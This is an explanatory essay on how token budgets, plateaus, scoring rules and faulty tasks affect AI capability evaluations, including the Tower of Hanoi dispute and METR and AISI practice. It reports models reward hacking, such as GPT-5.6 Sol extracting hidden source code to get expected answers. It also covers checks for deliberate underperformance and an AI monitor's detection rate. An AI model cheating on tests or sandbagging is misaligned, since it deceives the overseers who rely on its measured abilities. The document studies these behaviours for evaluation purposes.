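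The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released in the year before the July post, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. With 60% steeper growth, they would double about every 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month estimate came from a longer period.

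The estimates at 50 million tokens may also be less reliable, because few of the tasks are still difficult for the best models. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI warned then that removing the cap would make success rates too high to estimate a reliable time horizon. METR has a similar problem with software tasks. It checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

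### Whether newer models gain more

Larger budgets used to matter less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. Some later tests had the same result. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from much larger budgets on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, perhaps because it used the extra tokens unproductively.

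In its March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models released from November 2025 made much better use of large budgets than older models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%, with no plateau.

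McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
- Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them.

Newer models improved most consistently in reach. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance of reaching a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on all six benchmarks except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Despite these average gains, AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

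Researchers disagree about whether newer models also gain more from each extra token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful budget has grown but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little change on the other three benchmarks. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of tests.

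A larger budget does not always change how models compare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the open model GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months earlier. The same was true with 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks.

AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built without deliberately including a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault.

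GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 50 million tokens, which was generous for AISI's tests in March, would therefore have turned at least half of the 12 successes into failures. The range may take even more tokens to complete, because a configuration error let the models start with more access to the network than AISI intended.

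### Plateaus with other causes

A curve can be flat for reasons other than a lack of ability. The agent may have reached a limit on turns or time, or lost important details when the scaffold shortened its context. Agents also stop early, and *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that they often declared a task impossible in their summaries of earlier work.

How the runs ended is a useful check. These figures from McFadyen and colleagues cover runs in which the model was told whether its answers were correct. Each run stopped at the first correct answer. The last column adds the runs that reached the cap to the correct ones, as in the worst-case bounds described earlier.

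| Benchmark | Correct | Repeated an answer | Reached the cap | Most a larger cap could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the cap further could add at most 0.3 points, because nearly all the failed runs had ended when the model kept submitting the same answer. This is much stronger evidence that tokens were not the limit than the flat slope is. The models might still have found better answers if a scaffold had sent them back to try a new approach. On TerminalBench, as many as 13 points could depend on the cap.

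HealthBench is a more extreme case. Without feedback, every run ended because the model repeated an answer, and none used up its 10 million tokens. The flat curve therefore can't show how the models would do if they spent all 10 million tokens on a medical question.

A change in the number of runs can also distort a curve at high token budgets. In AISI's April chart for The Last Ones, the curves for three models average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If those five were already ahead of the others, the average would jump at 10 million even if no agent made progress there.

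Sometimes the plateau comes from the model's training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers within a token limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that this can improve accuracy near that limit while reducing the benefit of larger budgets. The trained model may do worse at a large budget than it did before this training. Its accuracy does level off, but that level isn't necessarily the highest it could reach with further training.

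As on RE-Bench, a single run can stop improving with a larger budget when several shorter runs would still help. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, using ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs enough tokens to make progress.

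*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar crossover on open-ended tasks. Agents improved quickly at first, then so slowly that starting fresh attempts would have been a better use of the tokens. An evaluator who sees a plateau in single runs should therefore try splitting the budget across several attempts before concluding that more tokens don't help.

### Credit for any correct answer

Repeated submissions can make the curve too high, because a run usually gets full credit if any of its answers is right, even if a later one is wrong. Suppose each answer a model submits to a question has an independent 10% chance of being right. With ten submissions, its chance of credit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A user who can't tell which answer is right would still get the correct one only 10% of the time.

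McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the first answer to the best of all the answers. Averaged over the two conditions, it was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. Scores rose by just over 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and by about 10 on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, resubmission helped even though a larger token budget hardly did. The answers are short, so a model can submit several within a small budget. (For this comparison the study also turned HealthBench's points into pass or fail.)

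Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't. Its questions have short answers, and McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice ones so that a model couldn't guess its way through the options. Even so, being told that an answer is wrong rules it out and gives the model a reason to continue.

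Whether feedback on correctness is fair depends on the use the evaluator has in mind. A programmer can run tests on a repair, and someone attacking a network can usually see whether they got in, but a patient who asks a medical question has no answer key. McFadyen and colleagues say that such feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning.

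To see how much the scoring rule mattered, the researchers took the runs without feedback and scored only the first or last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The study reports no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they found it. That must refer to scoring the last answer, because the best answers there beat the first ones by 12.7 points even without feedback.

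The main conclusions about larger budgets and parallel runs stayed the same under all three rules. The choice of rule therefore affects the curve's height more than whether it rises. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks, so users may be able to get part of the extra credit.

More submissions also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a comparison with two stronger graders found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, the chance of a false success is about 0.5% with ten wrong answers and about 5% with 100. Errors this rare can't explain the gains in the study, but a less accurate grader could produce a rising curve through false acceptances alone.

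### Finding where a plateau begins

METR often keeps spending well into the flat part of the curve to be sure that a model's performance has levelled off, so its total spending on a model doesn't show how much the model needed. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's chart of time horizon against cost to find where the flat part begins.

Ord divided the cost of a run by the time the task takes a human, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. If H(c) is the time horizon at cost c, the hourly cost is c/H(c). It is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where a 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. At lower costs, the same increase lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and at higher costs by less.

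Ord's saturation point, one way to mark the start of a plateau, is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would lengthen it by about 26%. Ord accepts that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Costs differed greatly between the two points. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per human hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its plateau. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 at its sweet spot and about $350 for tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord read these figures from a chart that covered only a few models, and some of the OpenAI prices may have been too high.

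AISI's cybersecurity results fall between Ord's two points. From 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon grew from about 2 to 14 hours, so a 1% increase in the budget lengthened it by about 0.65% on average. By Ord's definitions, these models were on average past the sweet spot but still far from saturation. (This treats the token cap as the cost, although many runs finish before reaching it.)

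Ord took the results as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best AI work was rising, and that METR's trend partly reflected spending that developers could not keep increasing. Greenblatt argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending, since models use more computing power partly because they complete larger tasks. Larger tasks explain a rise in the cost per task but not in the hourly cost, because Ord had already divided the cost by the task's length in human hours.

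Agents that leave work until the budget is nearly gone, as GPT-5 did, can also create a false plateau. Some of METR's curves stay flat for a long stretch, during which an evaluator might have stopped, and then rise again at the end.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at small budgets, because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as runs that never succeed use more tokens. Suppose five of ten runs succeed, after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 million tokens, a sixth succeeds after 20 million, and the other four never do. If each run stops when it succeeds, a budget of 4 million tokens per run uses 36 million in total, or 7.2 million per success. A budget of 20 million gains one more success but uses 116 million in total, or about 19 million per success.

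| Cap | Successes | Tokens used | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 1 | 20M | 20.0M |
| 4M | 5 | 36M | 7.2M |
| 10M | 5 | 66M | 13.2M |
| 20M | 6 | 116M | 19.3M |

The cheapest cap is 4 million, but stopping there would miss the last success. AISI suggests that using the cheapest cap can help evaluators measure capability without overspending. It suits a company that wants work done cheaply, but the late success matters most to an evaluator who needs to know whether a dangerous task is possible at all.

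The choice also depends on prices. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Curves plotted against tokens do not show that an attacker with $85 could make one such run with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

A single long run is often affordable. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run in the March study cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. But a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each, so AISI would like to predict results at large budgets from smaller ones. In July it still called this an open question.

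The simplest way to estimate success at a larger budget is to extend the curve in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of tokens. If success rises from 20% at 1 million tokens to 35% at 10 million, the line gives 50% at 100 million. But the curve could flatten just after 10 million, and the results up to that point would be the same in either case.

Jorgensen and colleagues use results for individual tasks instead. They fitted a statistical model to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, and found that this was enough to distinguish one generation of AI models from the next. The full test, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run, could use more than 1,300 times as many tokens. However, distinguishing two generations is easier than predicting how many tasks a new model will solve. They also found that the tasks a new model solves for the first time are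 hard to predict.

Forecasts for a single run are even weaker. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the first 5–20% of an AI research agent's progress curve and asked them to predict the rest. None did better than assuming the score would stay where it was. The agents' scores stayed flat for long stretches between occasional jumps, and the language models predicted gains that did not occur.

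Several runs of the same task were more informative. The forecaster, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the tasks by room for improvement. Its ranking scored 0.42 on the study's measure when it had two runs of each task and 0.63 when it had eight. An evaluator could use such a ranking to decide which tasks should get the longest runs, even if it doesn't show how high the scores will go.

*TokenCast* (2026) predicts, during a run, how many tokens the run will use. It replayed 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 repairing software and used its forecasts to decide when to stop them. At each of seven budgets, it completed at least as many runs as a fixed cap would have. But a completed run may still contain a wrong repair, so these forecasts can reduce the cost of a test but don't predict its score.

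For now, an evaluator who wants to use short runs still needs some long ones to check the forecast. One approach is to run every task at a small budget, write down a prediction for the large budget, and continue a random sample of the cut-off runs to the large budget. In the straight-line example, a result near 50% at 100 million tokens would support the forecast, while a result near 35% would show that the curve had flattened.

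## Arguing from failed runs to a missing ability

When a model fails a task every time, people may conclude that it can't do the task or, if the runs ended at a limit, that it would have succeeded with more room. Both conclusions depend on premises that people often leave unstated, and evaluators can check most of those.

### From "it never succeeded" to "it can't"

The first argument is that a model with the ability would have succeeded at least once, and this one never did, so it lacks the ability. This conclusion follows only if five other things are true.

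| Premise | How it can be false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The task was solvable | It has no solution, or needs a tool the agent lacks | Have a person or another agent solve it in the same set-up |
| The budget was large enough | Runs hit the cap on the way to an answer | Continue a random sample of the cut-off runs |
| The answer fitted the output limit | A full answer is longer than the model may write | Calculate the length of a correct answer |
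| The model was trying to finish | It refused, held back on purpose or cut the job short | Read the transcripts and rerun with clearer instructions |
| The scorer would have recognised success | It rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Feed it known correct answers and review failures by hand |

Small doubts about each of the five premises add up. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has the ability and is 90% sure of each premise, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Suppose also that a model with the ability would almost certainly succeed at least once if all five hold, and would always fail if any is false. The probability that the model fails every run is then 41% if it has the ability and 100% if it doesn't. Seeing only failures therefore raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to only 71%. If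 the evaluator is 99% sure of each premise, it rises to 95%. More runs of the same test would barely change either result.

The number of runs matters too, even if every premise holds. METR runs each task in its time-horizon tests six times. A model that succeeds 39% of the time would still fail all six runs about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so six failures don't rule out a substantial success rate.

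Records with no successes are also common. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed may include some it can't do and some that are faulty.

### From "it was unfinished" to "it could have"

The opposite argument needs premises of its own:

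- The limit was the only thing that stopped the model from succeeding.
- With more room, the run would have ended in an answer.
- The answer would have been right.
- The model would have reached it by permitted means.

AISI has six cybersecurity tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, which is good evidence that the cap had caused its earlier failures on that task.

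But the first two premises are often false. A run may be stuck in a loop, or the model may have refused the task. In the counting test described earlier, half of the model configurations that had run out of tokens ran out again when given four times as many. The third premise is false when the work already contains an error that the model won't go back to fix. Resuming a random sample of the runs tests all three premises at once.

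The last premise needs a separate check, because a longer run also gives a model more time to find a way around the task. In METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An evaluator therefore has to review the new successes as well as count them.

One genuine success shows that a model can sometimes do a task, but no number of failures shows that it never can. This doesn't justify crediting a model with a success it hasn't had. If nobody has checked the premises of the argument from success or the argument from failure, the model's ability is unknown.

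### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Both arguments featured in a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg available. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

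The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 samples from each model at each size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which varied between models. Near that size the models also began to reason less, although most runs were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well the models' reasoning scales with problem difficulty.

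Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mostly from the design of the test. Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen later said it had begun as a joke. The objections still deserve an answer because they concern the premises in the table above.

#### Whether the answer fitted

The first version of the comment assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves so far at every step. The tokens needed would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Most of the models collapsed before nine disks, so the token limit looked like a good explanation.

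Readers pointed out that the models don't work this way. For large puzzles, they go straight to the final list. Lawsen corrected the calculation to about 10 tokens per move, or 10(2ᴺ − 1) tokens for N disks, plus some overhead.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no errors at a fixed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
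| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 43% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0% |

The 64,000-token limit makes it impossible to list every move for 13 or more disks. It can't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, because a model could write out the eight-disk solution 25 times within the limit. The correction therefore removed the comment's strongest argument, although Lawsen still concluded that the failures reflected constraints on the length of solutions.

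#### Whether the models were trying to finish

Lawsen's revised claim is that the models chose to stop. The evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping by choice would explain why the models used fewer tokens on larger puzzles, and it would mean the failures were partly due to the instructions.

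But if a run failed only because the model ended its list early, the listed moves should be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong ones. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around move 100 of the 1,023 required. The researchers also kept only samples that followed the requested format, which included a sequence of moves, so the results may leave out some replies that only described the pattern. Some runs probably did fail because the model stopped, but the comment doesn't estimate how many. Counting the lists that were correct up to where they ended would show how many did.

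*BeyondBench* (2025) prints a run that could easily be mistaken for an unfinished one. The small model Qwen3 4B, with reasoning turned off, attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It made an illegal move at step 23 and continued to step 63, where its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg. A solution takes at least 127 moves, so the list was much too short, but a larger budget would not have corrected the illegal move.

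#### Errors that add up

A third explanation is that the models knew the method but made mistakes while carrying it out. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless list of M moves is pᴹ, which falls quickly as M grows. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of nine puzzles, gives a similar reason for the sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen objects that this kind of argument ignores models' ability to recognise their limits and adapt.

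A fixed error rate doesn't fit the results well, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, as in the last column of the table, it made about one error in 600 moves. At that rate, it would still solve 43% of puzzles with nine disks. With ten disks, its first error came around move 100, which suggests a rate closer to one in 100. With twelve, the first error came before move 50, which suggests at least one in 50. So the model seems to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of.

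Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the solution algorithm, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. This counts against the idea that the models failed because they couldn't work out what to do. The researchers found the result surprising, because following a method should be easier than finding one. It is less surprising if the models already knew the method, since a reminder would help neither a model that makes mistakes while carrying it out nor one that stops early.

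#### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. One of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says there were too few trials for a reliable statistical result. Listing every move for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, which is more than the models' limit.

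The test shows that these models could write the method as a working program, but not that they could work through the moves themselves. The program is a common textbook exercise, and the same few lines work for three disks or 15, so a model may have remembered it. Running the program gives the right moves either way, but the original test measured whether the model could produce them itself.

A better test of Lawsen's explanation would keep the task the same but remove the pressure to be brief. An evaluator could ask for the moves 50 at a time, starting each instalment from a correct position. If the model got every instalment right, its failures on the full list would come from the list's length or from stopping early. If it made mistakes within the instalments, it would have trouble with the moves themselves.

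#### The unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen is also right to object to another puzzle, River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and a score of zero on those puzzles is no evidence of what a model can do.

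The failure remains even without the impossible puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible, but doesn't say how often they recognised it.

In a third puzzle, Blocks World, the instructions were to find the shortest way to rearrange some stacks of blocks, but the scorer accepted any valid way. Finding the shortest way is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have used up tokens on a search that could not improve its score.

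#### What remains of each side

The models failed to write correct lists at eight to 12 disks, even though the puzzles were solvable and the answers fitted within the output limit. But failing to write a long list without mistakes is a narrower weakness than being unable to reason about the puzzle, and the program test suggests that at least some models understood the method. Lawsen's comment shows that parts of the original test were faulty, but not that the models could have produced the missing lists.

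Researchers have since designed tests with these objections in mind. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which is always solvable, with at most eight disks. Its budget of 30,000 tokens is nearly 12 times what the longest list of moves needs. A failure there therefore can't be due to an impossible puzzle or a lack of room for the answer.

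### How METR treats budgets and faulty tasks

METR has to make similar judgements when it estimates a model's time horizon. It first runs each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

The token budget considered large enough for a test has changed. In a reply about METR's tests of o3, Lucas Sato explained that the limit of 2 million tokens was originally meant to be too high to matter, but might be out of date. In November 2025, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget up to then, partly because a restriction in OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action. The model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that a higher budget was unlikely to help.

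For some models, the score rose just before the limit, when the scaffold reminded them to submit. Some of those runs may already have contained a good solution, and without the reminder they would have counted as failures only because the model hadn't submitted it.

METR also read many of the failed runs by hand. Some tasks were ambiguous or assumed the agent had tools it lacked. METR identified seven problem tasks and recalculated the time horizon without them. It did the same for reward hacks, runs in which the model cheated instead of solving the task. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of those as cheating.

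| Treatment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating fails, all tasks count | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating fails, seven tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating succeeds, all tasks count | about 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating succeeds, seven tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |

Removing the seven tasks raised the estimate by about 28%. METR calls the procedure highly biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs, so any tasks whose faults let the model pass undeservedly stayed in. Even so, the rise was small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which had a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

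To see how high a score the tasks allowed, METR imagined an agent that did as well on each task as the best agent it had tested. This composite had a time horizon of about ten hours, or more than 15 without the seven tasks. Most of the failures were therefore on tasks that some agent had solved, which is a cheap way to check that a task is solvable. (The composite benefits from luck, and some of its successes may have been cheating.)

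METR also considered whether a model might fail on purpose. It concluded that this was unlikely for GPT-5, partly from an AI review of the model's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of deliberate failure. The monitor it used had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so the lack of a warning is useful but incomplete evidence.

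By June 2026, the treatment of a single group of runs could change the result completely. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The choices resemble those for cut-off runs:

- Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400.
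- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting estimates robust.

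### AISI and the failed industrial-control test

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated cyberattacks. The model completed The Last Ones, an attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck on parts of the simulation that involve ordinary IT.

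The same reasoning applies to any task with several stages. An agent that never gets through the office network scores zero, no matter how well it could handle the industrial controls. An evaluator could test that skill separately by starting the agent beyond the office network, as in the milestone tests described earlier.

The budget may also have been too small. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the model's performance on the simulated attacks was still improving as it approached that limit.

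By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. This doesn't prove that the April version could have completed Cooling Tower with more tokens, since the newer one was more capable. But it does show that the April result didn't reflect a lasting weakness in the model.

AISI was equally careful about the successful runs, concluding only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

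### How much proof a decision needs

How thoroughly an evaluator should check these premises depends on the decision. Ten failed runs may be enough to reject a product but far too few to declare a model safe.

#### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Someone who says a model can't do something dangerous has to defend every premise of the first argument, because an attacker can fix the evaluator's mistakes. The attacker may have a larger budget, a better scaffold or a way around refusals.

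The standard of proof follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability. Clearing the model is the better choice only if

p × (cost of clearing a dangerous model) < (1 − p) × (cost of restricting a harmless one).

If the first loss is 100 times the second, p has to be below 1/101, or about 1%, to clear the model. In the earlier example, an evaluator who was 99% sure of each of the five premises had about a 5% chance of being wrong about the missing ability, which is too high to clear the model.

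METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied less on failures at particular tasks. The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours (three of the five used an early version). Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, so they could not have established whether the model could do such projects. METR instead used past trends to estimate how good OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It allowed for better models that OpenAI might already have in private, and it took a value near the top of the plausible range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

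Because agents had usually done worse in messy real work than in tests, METR judged that even 20 hours would be too low for the dangers it was considering, such as an AI system speeding up AI research more than tenfold. Even the most generous estimate in the table, about 5 hours, was far below that, so METR didn't have to decide exactly how to treat the faulty tasks or the cheating. But the conclusion also depended on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified, and METR warned that a sudden technical breakthrough could make the forecast wrong.

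That approach is harder to use when the estimates range from 11 to more than 270 hours, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

#### Predicting performance at a fixed price

For a company with a fixed budget, an unfinished run is a failure, and so is a run that the model ended early because the answer was getting long. The company can therefore drop the premises about the budget and the model's effort, as long as the test uses the same limits and instructions as the real work.

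The argument needs solvable tasks and a reliable scorer, and false successes matter as much as false failures. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks in 2025, the code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. A company that relied on the tests would have expected far more usable code than it got.

Faulty tasks matter much more when measuring high reliability. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to fall short of 99% reliability.

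#### Ranking models

Ranking models requires less proof of each model's ability, because some errors affect all the models alike. Removing the seven faulty tasks raised the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 28% each, so the comparison between them hardly changed. AISI likewise keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, although it says the cap understates what the models can do.

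A shared limit is only fair if it affects the models about equally. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cybersecurity tasks every time under the token cap, while GPT-5.5 needed more tokens for one of them. The cap put Mythos Preview slightly ahead, but both models could solve all six tasks without it. That difference matters to someone choosing a model for work under a tight budget, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 lacked a skill that Mythos Preview had.

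The choice of scaffold can have a similar effect. METR's preliminary tests suggested that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. If an evaluator had tested this model with Codex and a rival model with METR's scaffold, the ranking could have reflected the scaffolds more than the models.
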